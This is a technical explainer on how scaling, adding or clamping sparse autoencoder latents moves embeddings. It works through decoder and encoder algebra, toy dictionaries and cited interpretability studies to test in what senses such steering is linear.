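# Steering embeddings by scaling sparse autoencoder latents, and when the effect is linear

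## What are embeddings, sparse autoencoders and latent scaling?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine learning model uses to represent an item such as a sentence, a photograph or a document. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a short list of active components, or latents, many of which match a topic or property that a person can name. Latent scaling means multiplying one latent by some factor and converting the result back into an embedding, which should carry more or less of that property than the original. Researchers use latent scaling and closely related methods to steer search engines, image classifiers and language models. The operation is often described as linear, but that description covers several separate claims, and some can be true while others are false.

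### Embeddings and directions that carry meaning

An embedding x is a list of d numbers, with d the same for every input. The text model e5-large-v2, the test case in Shin and Kim's *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), turns every sentence into 1,024 numbers. A single number usually means nothing on its own, so embeddings are compared by their positions relative to each other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A semantic search engine embeds the query and ranks documents by this score. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) explains that the image and text encoders of CLIP, an OpenAI model, map into one shared space, so a program can classify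 a photograph by finding the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

Directions in such a space can carry meaning too. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". The subtraction cancels what the two words share and leaves a direction, roughly "from country to capital", that can be added to other words. This pattern doesn't always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

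The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this observation to the claim that neural networks represent concepts, or features, as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the embedding as a weighted sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths a₁, a₂, …, the embedding is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where each w is the fixed direction of its feature. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", which a model might store as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to embedding is a sum. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since some language models arrange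 the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, layer, feature and data. That seems right for steering too, where the hypothesis may hold for one latent and fail for another.

A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged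 them as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like a slight presence of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty input. Recovery therefore requires that few features be present at a time and, in this scheme, a nonlinear step. It is an open question how far these toy results apply to large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in those models as a hypothesis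 rather than an established fact.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo superposition. From a large collection of embeddings, without labels, it learns a set of directions such that a few of them at a time add up to roughly the right vector. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b_pre, often close to the average embedding, multiplies by a matrix W_enc with n rows, and adds a second fixed vector b_enc. The resulting n numbers are called pre-activations. The function σ then sets most of them to zero, which gives the code z. Each of the code's n coordinates is a latent. A latent's value for a given input is its activation, and the support is the set of latents with nonzero activations. Much of the literature also uses "activations" for the internal vectors of a language model, but here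 the word refers only to latents. Usually n is much larger than d. For example, Shin and Kim expanded 1,024 numbers into 12,288 latents, of which 32 are active for any one sentence.

The decoder multiplies each activation by the matching column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec. Column i is the decoder direction d_i, so the decoded embedding is x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_n d_n. This is the form that the linear representation hypothesis predicts. x̂ approximates x but rarely equals it. In Shin and Kim's case, it captured about 93% of the variance.

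Published versions differ slightly in their fixed vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use one vector for both b_pre and b_dec, while others leave b_pre out. This choice doesn't change what the encoder can compute, since W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc equals W_enc x plus a constant. More importantly, each latent has two vectors, a row of W_enc that detects the feature and a column of W_dec that writes it to the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that only the W_dec column is a natural candidate for the feature's direction, because a good detector also has to compensate for whatever else is in the input. Shin and Kim tie the two matrices, but many SAEs let them differ.

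The decoder directions also cannot all be perpendicular, because there are 12,288 of them in only 1,024 dimensions. For that many unit-length directions, the root-mean-square cosine similarity between pairs must be at least about 0.03, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. Shin and Kim measured a mean of 0.041, which is low, but this average gives little information about the closest pairs.

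Training adjusts the matrices and fixed vectors to make a loss small, on average over the collection:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the decoded embedding. The second, weighted by λ, penalises codes that are not sparse. The penalty S is commonly either the sum of the absolute activations (L1) or the number of active latents (L0). L1 is easier to train with, but it penalises large activations more than small ones. For example, if a single latent has a unit-length decoder direction and a correct activation of 3, and λ = 1, the loss as a function of the activation a is (3 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 2.5. The SAE therefore learns activations that are too small, an effect known as shrinkage. L0 doesn't cause shrinkage, because it penalises activations of 2.5 and 3 equally.

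The remaining choice is σ. Three options dominate, and a row of four pre-activations, (3.0, 0.4, −1.0, 1.2), shows how they differ.

| Choice of σ | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | keep positive values, set the rest to zero | (3.0, 0.4, 0, 1.2) |
| JumpReLU, threshold θ = 0.5 | keep values above θ unchanged, set the rest to zero | (3.0, 0, 0, 1.2) |
| top-k, with k = 1 | keep the k largest values, set the rest to zero | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) |

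ReLU lets the 0.4 through, though a value that small may well be interference. Lowering b_enc by 0.5 would remove it, but would also cut 3.0 to 2.5 and 1.2 to 0.7. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* to avoid this side effect. Each latent learns its own threshold, and values above it pass through unchanged while the rest become zero. Gao and colleagues instead used top-k, which fixes the number of active latents in advance, so training needs only the first term of the loss and no sparsity penalty.

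A variant of top-k ranks values by absolute size. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for image embeddings. With k = 3, ordinary top-k would keep 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 from the row above, while the variant would keep 3.0, 1.2 and −1.0. The variant therefore allows negative activations, which the other rules in the table normally prevent.

### From word arithmetic to latent scaling

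Adding "woman minus man" to a word vector was already a kind of steering, but somebody had to supply the pair of words. SAEs, which Jørgensen and Hansen trace to work by Andrew Ng in 2011, find their directions without such pairs. They became a standard tool for studying language models in 2023 and 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported latents that were easier to interpret than the components other methods found. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, but about 65% of them never became active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). One of the active latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures, and raising its activation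 steered the model's answers towards the bridge. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

The language models from this period have long had successors, but the equations above have hardly changed, and researchers have since applied them to finished embeddings. The SAEs for Claude and GPT-4 worked on hidden states, which are vectors in the middle of a network that later layers go on to process. A finished embedding has no later layers to pass through and goes straight into a similarity score. An early example is *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which used the embeddings of about 420,000 scientific abstracts. Chatzoudis and colleagues followed with a method for images, Visual Sparse Steering. More recent work is largely about search. *Xetrieval* (2026) trains one SAE on queries and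 documents together to explain why they match, and *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does something similar for medical texts.

Scaling a latent means multiplying its activation z_i by a factor γ, called the gain, and decoding the edited code. A gain of 1 changes nothing, a gain of 0 removes the latent, and a gain of 2 doubles its activation. The change in the activation is called the step, δ = (γ − 1)z_i. With a gain of 1.5, an activation of 2 rises to 3, so the step is 1. With the same gain, the step is 0.1 if the activation is 0.2, and 0 if the latent is inactive. Scaling therefore can't introduce a concept whose latent is inactive. That requires clamping, which sets the activation to a chosen value α regardless of the input. The step is then α − z_i.

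Shin and Kim give an example from search. Their query was a sentence about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, and the best match in their collection was about safety during maintenance work. When they set a latent labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero (a gain of 0), that match dropped to ninth place and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. This is a single hand-picked query, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is.

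### Linear, affine and positively homogeneous maps

A map f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(tx) = t f(x) for all vectors x and y and every number t. Multiplying a vector by a matrix is the standard example.

An affine map is a linear map plus a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine. Each additional degree Celsius adds 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, but doubling the Celsius temperature does not double the Fahrenheit temperature, since 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F. In everyday speech and much technical writing, people also call affine maps linear. The decoder of an SAE is affine because it adds a constant vector, b_dec.

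A map is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. ReLU has this property because it leaves positive inputs unchanged and sends negative inputs to 0, which stays 0 when multiplied. But applying such a map to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and adding the outputs. For example, ReLU(3 − 1) is 2, while ReLU(3) + ReLU(−1) is 3.

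### Four claims in one word

"Linear" has several meanings when it describes how a model stores concepts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes concepts that a flat boundary can separate, concepts that have a direction, and concepts whose vectors add up to the vectors of their combinations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. The statement that steering is linear is instead about what happens when someone edits a latent, and it combines four claims.

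1. Linear in the step: the embedding moves in proportion to the change made to the latent. A step of 2 moves it twice as far as a step of 1, in the same direction. Anyone who tunes the strength of an edit by turning a single dial relies on this.

2. Linear in the input: a given set of gains acts on every embedding as one fixed affine map. There would then be a matrix A and a vector c, the same for all inputs, such that the steered embedding is always Ax + c. An engineer could compute A and c once, apply them to a whole database and never run the encoder again.

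3. Proportional read-back: if the steered embedding goes through the encoder a second time, the latents in the new code differ from the old ones in proportion to the step. In the ideal case the edited latent shows exactly the step and every other latent stays where it was. This is what a user expects who checks an edit by encoding the result.

4. Proportional in effect: a similarity score, a ranking or the output of a model changes in proportion to the step. For most users this is the claim that counts, since they care about search results or generated text and not about the position of a vector.

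The first claim is about varying the step for a fixed input, and the second is about varying the input with fixed gains. The third adds another pass through the encoder, and the fourth adds whatever the embedding is used for. The claims are tested in order in the following sections.

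## How far does the embedding move when a latent is scaled?

The claim that an edit is linear in the step follows from the form of the decoder alone. The decoder turns a code z into the embedding x̂ = b_dec + W_dec z. If someone changes the code from z to z′, the decoded embedding moves by

(b_dec + W_dec z′) − (b_dec + W_dec z) = W_dec(z′ − z)

because the fixed vector b_dec is in both terms and cancels. Scaling latent i changes a single coordinate of the code, from z_i to γz_i. Only column i of W_dec then contributes, and the embedding moves by

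(γ − 1) z_i d_i

This displacement is the step δ multiplied by the decoder direction, so the edit is linear in the step.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, derive the same formula for image models, which split a picture into small squares, or patches, and represent each patch by its own vector. They scale one latent in the patches and turn the result back into a picture to see what the latent stands for. A single gain moves every patch's vector in the same direction, but the distance depends on the latent's activation in that patch. They also use negative gains, which make the activation negative. A ReLU encoder never produces negative activations, but the formula still applies.

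The encoder affects the displacement only through the value of z_i, so the derivation holds whichever encoder produced that value. For example, *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) replaces the usual encoder with one that multiplies a cosine similarity by a learned power of the input's length. This encoder is much further from linear than ReLU, but the decoder is the ordinary one, so the displacement is still (γ − 1)z_i d_i. The displacement is also the same whether the decoded vector replaces the original embedding or only the change is added to it, as Gu and colleagues prefer.

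### A toy dictionary

An SAE with three latents in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Its decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The encoder uses the same three vectors, b_enc and b_dec are zero, and top-1 selection keeps only the largest pre-activation. For the embedding x = (2, 0.5), the pre-activations are 2, 0.5 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. The code is therefore z = (2, 0, 0), which decodes to (2, 0). Scaling latent 1 has these results:

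| Gain γ | New activation | Step δ | Displacement | Decoded embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | (4, 0) | (6, 0) |

The displacement is proportional to γ − 1, so doubling the gain γ from 1.5 to 3 quadruples the displacement. Removing the latent (γ = 0) and doubling it (γ = 2) move the embedding the same distance in opposite directions.

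Adding 1 to latent 3 moves the embedding by (0.6, 0.8), to (2.6, 0.8), but scaling latent 3 does nothing because it is inactive. This severely limits scaling in practice, since 99.7% of the latents in Shin and Kim's SAE are inactive for any one sentence.

A latent can be inactive even when its property is present in the input. Latent 3 had a pre-activation of 1.6, not far below the highest value of 2, and was set to zero only because top-1 selection keeps a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another cause, called absorption. A specialised latent can take over a more general property, so that the latent for the general property stays at zero on inputs that plainly have it. Someone who scales that general latent will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the property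 is missing or doesn't matter.

### Multiplying, adding and clamping

Three common edits to a latent's activation are multiplying it by a gain, clamping it to a value α, and adding a fixed amount c. All three move the embedding along d_i, and they can be indistinguishable on a single input. The table below applies each edit to latent 1 of the toy dictionary for the embeddings (2, 0.5), (5, 1) and (0, 3), which have z₁ = 2, 5 and 0.

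| Edit | Displacement | z₁ = 2 | z₁ = 5 | z₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by γ = 1.5 | (γ − 1)z₁d₁ | (1, 0) | (2.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Add c = 1 | c d₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Clamp to α = 3 | (α − z₁)d₁ | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (3, 0) |

Only adding gives a displacement that doesn't depend on the input. It also doesn't need the encoder, since anyone with the decoder direction can add c d_i to an embedding directly. Multiplying has the largest effect where the latent is already strong, so it exaggerates existing differences between inputs. Clamping removes those differences by setting the latent to the same activation for every input, which raises it for some inputs and lowers it for others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how consistently a latent steers across contexts. It used adding because, with clamping, the changing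 sign of the edit would have caused part of any inconsistency.

Researchers often set a latent to zero, which is both a gain of 0 and a clamp to 0, to measure how much the latent matters. The size of this edit depends on the input, which complicates the average effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes that a fixed-size edit has no covariance with the gradient, which is the model's sensitivity to the edit. Setting a latent to zero can have one, because it makes the largest edits where the activation is high. If the model is also most sensitive there, the average effect will be larger than you would expect from the average edit and average sensitivity.

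All three edits are in use. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied selected latents by factors from 10 to 100, then built steering directions from the decoded vectors. It selected up to 50,000 latents at a time with Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than 100 with Gemma-2-2B, because the JumpReLU encoder had set most of the activations to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents, trying values from 100 to 575 and choosing the best one for each latent. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added to each latent its mean activation on examples that contained the instruction the model was meant to follow. This is the same as clamping to the mean when the latent is inactive, but when the latent is already at the mean, adding doubles it and clamping leaves it unchanged.

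The word "scaling" is not enough to tell which edit a paper uses, so reproducing a result requires the formula. He and colleagues write that they scale the decoder direction by a factor and add it, which is adding in the sense used here. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, also add a multiple of the decoder direction, and set the multiple to 1.5 to 2 times the "original activation level". If that means the activation on the same input, the gain is 2.5 to 3, because the added amount comes on top of the existing activation. If it means an average over other inputs, the edit is a fixed addition and has no single gain.

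### Editing several latents at once

If an edit changes many latents, the displacement is the sum of the separate ones:

W_dec(z′ − z) = δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + … + δ_n d_n

He and colleagues rely on this when they steer with 15 latents at a time. The edits can be made in any order, and decoding after each one gives the same result as decoding once at the end. Gains applied to the same latent multiply, however, so two gains of 2 make a gain of 4. Starting from an activation of 2, the first gain adds 2 and the second adds 4. These steps still sum to the total change of 6, as long as each is calculated from the current activation.

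The length of a combined displacement generally isn't the sum of the individual lengths, because the directions differ. In the toy dictionary, steps of 1 on latents 1 and 2 move the embedding by (1, 1), a distance of about 1.41. Steps of 1 on latents 1 and 3, whose directions are closer together, move it by (1.6, 0.8), a distance of about 1.79.

Edits to different latents can cancel completely. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, adding 1 to latent 3 while subtracting 0.6 from latent 1 and 0.8 from latent 2 leaves the embedding unchanged. Such combinations exist in any SAE with more latents than embedding dimensions. Shin and Kim's SAE has 11,264 more latents than dimensions, so there are at least that many independent ways to change the code without moving the embedding. A large change in the code can therefore move the embedding little or not at all, and two very different edits can have the same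 result.

Scaling every latent by the same gain γ moves the embedding by (γ − 1)(x̂ − b_dec), along the line from b_dec through x̂. This differs from scaling the embedding itself when b_dec is nonzero, because the decoder is then affine rather than linear. For example, if b_dec is (1, 1) and the decoded embedding is (3, 1), doubling every latent gives (5, 1), whereas doubling the embedding would give (6, 2).

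All of this concerns positions in embedding space. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) stresses that the effects on a model's behaviour may not add up in the same way, because later computation can make two edits reinforce or suppress each other.

### Why a step of 1 has no fixed meaning

The units of an SAE latent are arbitrary. Doubling a decoder column and halving the matching activations leaves the output unchanged, because (2d_i)(z_i/2) = z_i d_i. Suppose the toy dictionary had d₁ = (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), and an activation of 1 instead of 2. A gain of 1.5 would still move the embedding by 0.5 × 1 × (2, 0) = (1, 0). Adding 1 would move it by (2, 0), twice as far as before, and clamping to 3 would move it by (3 − 1) × (2, 0) = (4, 0), four times as far. Gains can therefore be compared between two SAEs that have learned the same latent in different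 units, but raw steps can't. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a coefficient of 1 may not be an equal intervention in two SAEs.

An L1 penalty favours longer columns because they allow smaller activations, which lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to keep every column at length 1. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) explains how to do this. At each update, the training program removes the part of the gradient that points along the column, then rescales the column to correct the small drift that remains. Naihin and Stambler call unit-length columns standard practice. The other remedy is to penalise z_i‖d_i‖, the activation times the length of its column, which stays the same when a longer column is offset by a smaller activation. This removes the incentive to lengthen columns but lets them keep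 different lengths, so a step of 1 can move the embedding different distances even for two latents of the same SAE.

The columns can also be normalised after training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this and rescales the encoder's weights and bias to compensate, which leaves the output unchanged. This works with ReLU because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. With top-k, however, the rescaling can change which latents rank highest. In the example above, halving the first pre-activation gives 1, 0.5 and 1.6, and top-1 selection would then choose latent 3. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, include an option that prevents this by multiplying each pre-activation by the length of the vector that its latent decodes to, selecting the k largest, and then dividing by the same lengths.

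Even with unit-length columns, steps aren't comparable between models, because the vectors differ in length. Naihin and Stambler report typical lengths of about 407 at layer 27 of the language model Qwen3-8B and 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. A step of 1 along a unit-length column is therefore about 0.25% of the vector's length in Qwen3-8B and 16% in Mistral-7B. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of 100 to 575 and Duan used a coefficient of 1, but these numbers don't show that one study steered hundreds of times harder than the other.

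It is better to express a step relative to something measured. He and colleagues use the latent's own mean activation. If the column doubles, that mean halves, so their displacement doesn't depend on the units. In a second method, which steers with a combination of directions, Gu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the overall length of the patch vectors. Using the mean activation scales the step to what is typical for that latent, while a fixed fraction of the vector's length may be far more than the latent ever contributes on real inputs.

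### Decoders that are not affine

Everything so far depends on the decoder being affine. A decoder with a product term shows what can go wrong. Let two latents decode to

x̂ = z₁(1, 0, 0) + z₂(0, 1, 0) + z₁z₂(0, 0, 1)

The code (2, 1) then decodes to (2, 1, 2). Doubling latent 1 moves the embedding by (2, 0, 2), and tripling it moves the embedding by (4, 0, 4), twice as far. When only one latent is scaled, the movement is still proportional to the change in that latent, but its direction now depends on the other latent. If z₂ were 0, doubling latent 1 would move the embedding by (2, 0, 0).

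The displacements from scaling different latents also no longer add. Doubling latent 2 alone moves the embedding by (0, 1, 2), so the two separate displacements sum to (2, 1, 4), but doubling both latents together moves it by (2, 1, 6). The extra 2 is the product of the two increases in activation. With a squared term in the decoder, the effect would be nonlinear even for a single latent, since doubling an activation of 2 raises its square by 12 and tripling it raises the square by 32.

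PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder. Koromilas and colleagues added these terms because some combinations of concepts mean more than the sum of their parts. An ordinary SAE with latents for "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish a text about Starbucks from one that just mentions both. In PolySAE, a latent's contribution depends on which others are active. The added terms also include squares and cubes of single activations, so scaling one latent generally moves the embedding along a curve. Finding the displacement requires decoding the code before and after the edit and subtracting the first result from the second.

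The evidence that embeddings need such a decoder is mixed. Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in 12 combinations of language model and sparsity method. Classifiers that used a single latent did about 8% better on average with PolySAE. But its squared reconstruction error was lower in only three of the 12 cases and higher in seven, so the product terms didn't help to rebuild the vectors. They may instead have changed what the individual latents learned. The steering test is consistent with this. It added the first-order directions of two latents, such as "Canada" and "oil", to the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, and the intended word (here "Keystone", for the pipeline) rose in the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases. Because this edit adds a fixed vector, it is linear in the step with any decoder, and it doesn't test scaling a latent through the polynomial terms.

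*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that rebuild the matrix xxᵀ, which holds the product of every pair of coordinates of x, instead of x itself. They are affine in the space of these matrices, so scaling a latent moves the matrix by (γ − 1)z_i times a fixed matrix, just as in the ordinary formula. Recovering an embedding from the edited matrix is harder. Suppose x is (2, 0) and a latent's activation is the square of the first coordinate, which is 4. Doubling the activation gives 8, which corresponds to a coordinate of about 2.83 or −2.83. The coordinate has grown in size by a factor of about 1.41 instead of 2, and its sign is lost because x and −x have the same matrix. With several latents, the edited matrix may not correspond to any embedding.

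Naihin and Stambler tested a decoder that rescales its output to match the length of the input (both measured from b_dec). Scaling all the latents by the same factor then has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it. Scaling one latent rotates the vector without changing its length. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions decode to (2, 1). Doubling the activation of the first gives about (2.17, 0.54), and tripling it gives (2.21, 0.37). The second coordinate falls even though its latent's activation is unchanged, and each further increase in the first activation moves the vector less. This variant explained almost as much variance as the standard SAE (76.7% against 77.0%), so good reconstruction is not evidence that the displacement formula holds.

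Sometimes the nonlinearity is easy to miss. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) defines the decoder as g(W_dec z + b_dec), where g is often the same function as in the encoder. If g is ReLU, a coordinate that is −1 before g becomes 0 in the output. Raising that coordinate by 1 before g leaves the output unchanged, while raising it by 3 increases the output by 2.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines SAEs more generally, with a decoder that can be a neural network of several layers. Such a decoder has no column d_i. For a small step, the displacement is approximately δ times the derivative of the decoder with respect to z_i, but this derivative changes with the rest of the code, so the same latent can push different embeddings in different directions. The problem of units also remains. Lu and colleagues point out that the activations can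 shrink towards zero while some of the decoder's weights grow to compensate, and they penalize large weights to prevent this.

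## What follows if the encoder is linear too?

The displacement (γ − 1)z_i d_i is proportional to the step, but it also contains z_i, which the encoder computes from the embedding. Whether an edit is linear in the input therefore depends on the encoder. The simplest encoder has no σ, the function that sets most pre-activations to zero:

z = E(x − b)

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices (W_enc and W_dec above), and b is a fixed vector. The other fixed vector, b_enc, would only add a constant to the results below. This encoder's codes are not sparse, so few people would choose it for ordinary embeddings, but it is the only case where matrix algebra completely settles the first three claims.

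### One map for every input

Put the gains of all n latents on the diagonal of a matrix S, with zeros everywhere else. Scaling turns z into Sz, so the code changes by (S − I)z, where I is the identity matrix. Adding the decoded change to the original embedding gives

x′ = x + D(S − I)E(x − b)

The edited embedding is Ax + c, where A = I + D(S − I)E and c = −D(S − I)Eb. Neither A nor c depends on x, so the edit is linear in the input.

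The toy dictionary, with three latents in two dimensions, needs a new encoder for the linear case. Many linear encoders reconstruct every embedding exactly, and the pseudo-inverse of D gives the shortest codes. Its rows are (0.82, −0.24), (−0.24, 0.68) and (0.3, 0.4). The code of (2, 0.5) is then (1.52, −0.14, 0.8), which decodes to exactly (2, 0.5). For a gain of 2 on latent 1, A has the rows (1.82, −0.24) and (0, 1), and c is zero.

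An affine map sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs. Doubling latent 1 sends (2, 0.5) to (3.52, 0.5) and (0, 3) to (−0.72, 3). It sends the midpoint of the inputs, (1, 1.75), to (1.4, 1.75), which is the midpoint of the outputs. With the earlier top-1 encoder, doubling latent 1 sends (2, 0.5) to (4, 0.5) and leaves (0, 3) unchanged. If this map were affine, it would send (1, 1.75) to (2, 1.75), but the embedding doesn't move because latent 1 is inactive for (1, 1.75).

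The displacement is affine in x for every choice of gains only if the encoder is affine. If only latent i has a gain other than 1, the displacement is affine in x only when z_i is, and a latent that is active for some inputs and inactive for others is not affine.

With a linear encoder, activations can be negative. A gain above 1 therefore strengthens a property in inputs where the latent's activation is positive and weakens it where the activation is negative. For example, the activation of latent 1 for (0, 3) is −0.72, so doubling it pushes the embedding away from d₁.

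### What a second pass through the encoder returns

Suppose someone changes the code by Δz, decodes, and then encodes the steered embedding again. The embedding has moved by DΔz, so the new code differs from the original one by

E(DΔz) = GΔz, where G = ED

Read-back is therefore exactly proportional. Doubling the step doubles the change in every re-encoded latent. But for the step to come back unchanged, G must be the identity matrix. In the toy dictionary it is not:

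| Step of 1 on | Change in latent 1 | Change in latent 2 | Change in latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| latent 1 | 0.82 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
| latent 2 | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| latent 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The step still has its full effect on the embedding. The change (0.82, −0.24, 0.30) decodes to (1, 0), the same displacement as a step of 1 on latent 1 alone. The two codes differ by a multiple of the combination of latents that cancels in this dictionary. The encoder receives only the embedding, so its output is the same whichever code produced the displacement.

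The same problem affects every SAE with a linear encoder and more latents than dimensions. Changes to the code pass through an embedding of d numbers, so G has rank at most d, while the n × n identity has rank n. G therefore maps at least n − d independent changes to zero.

If reconstruction is perfect (DE = I), G is also a projection, because G² = E(DE)D = ED = G. Decoding and encoding a second time changes nothing. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, which is d here, so the share of a step that returns to the edited latent is d/n on average. In the toy dictionary, the shares 0.82, 0.68 and 0.50 add up to 2. For an SAE the size of Shin and Kim's, with twelve latents per dimension, a linear encoder with perfect reconstruction would return about 8% of the step on average. Setting a latent to zero, decoding, and encoding again would then leave 92% of its activation in place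 on average.

Gains also stop multiplying if the embedding is re-encoded between edits. For the embedding (2, 0.5), doubling latent 1 raises its activation from 1.52 to 3.04, but re-encoding the edited embedding gives only 2.77. A second doubling therefore moves the embedding to (6.29, 0.5), while a single gain of 4 would move it to (6.56, 0.5).

A different linear encoder can distribute the total of d differently but can't increase it. An encoder with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) also reconstructs every embedding in the toy example. It returns steps on latents 1 and 2 exactly, but latent 3 is always zero, and a step on it comes back as 0.6 on latent 1 and 0.8 on latent 2.

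A linear encoder can recover the activations exactly if the decoder directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. This requires at most d latents. If the toy dictionary had only latents 1 and 3, the encoder rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would recover both activations exactly. For example, the embedding 2d₁ + d₃ = (2.6, 0.8) gives the code (2, 1). With fewer than d latents, though, the decoder can't produce every embedding, and the reconstruction omits any part outside the span of the decoder directions.

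### Reconstruction does not determine the latents

Without σ, a latent is zero only when x − b is perpendicular to its encoder row, which almost never happens with ordinary embeddings. So the code is a list of n nonzero numbers, longer than the embedding and no easier to interpret.

A less obvious problem is that training a linear autoencoder only to reconstruct does not determine which set of directions it learns. The classical result relates these autoencoders to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that, for a linear autoencoder with p latents, where p is at most the number of dimensions, the squared error has one minimum, at which DE projects each vector onto the space spanned by the first p principal components.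 Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, so training has no poor local minimum to get stuck in.

This determines the product DE but not D and E individually. For any invertible matrix C, the decoder DC and the encoder C⁻¹E have the same product, so they give the same error. Baldi and Hornik expected the C that training produces to look rather random, and suggested that this was why earlier simulations had spread the work evenly across the hidden units and obscured the connection with PCA.

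The choice of C affects which concepts a steering edit changes. Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, and the learned axes are rotated by 45° from them. Reconstruction is just as good, but a step of 1 on one latent now changes both concepts by 0.71. Read-back doesn't detect this mixing. With p independent directions, the new G is C⁻¹GC, which is the identity whenever G was. In that case, encoding the edited embedding again shows one latent changed by exactly the right amount, even though the embedding has moved along a blend of two concepts.

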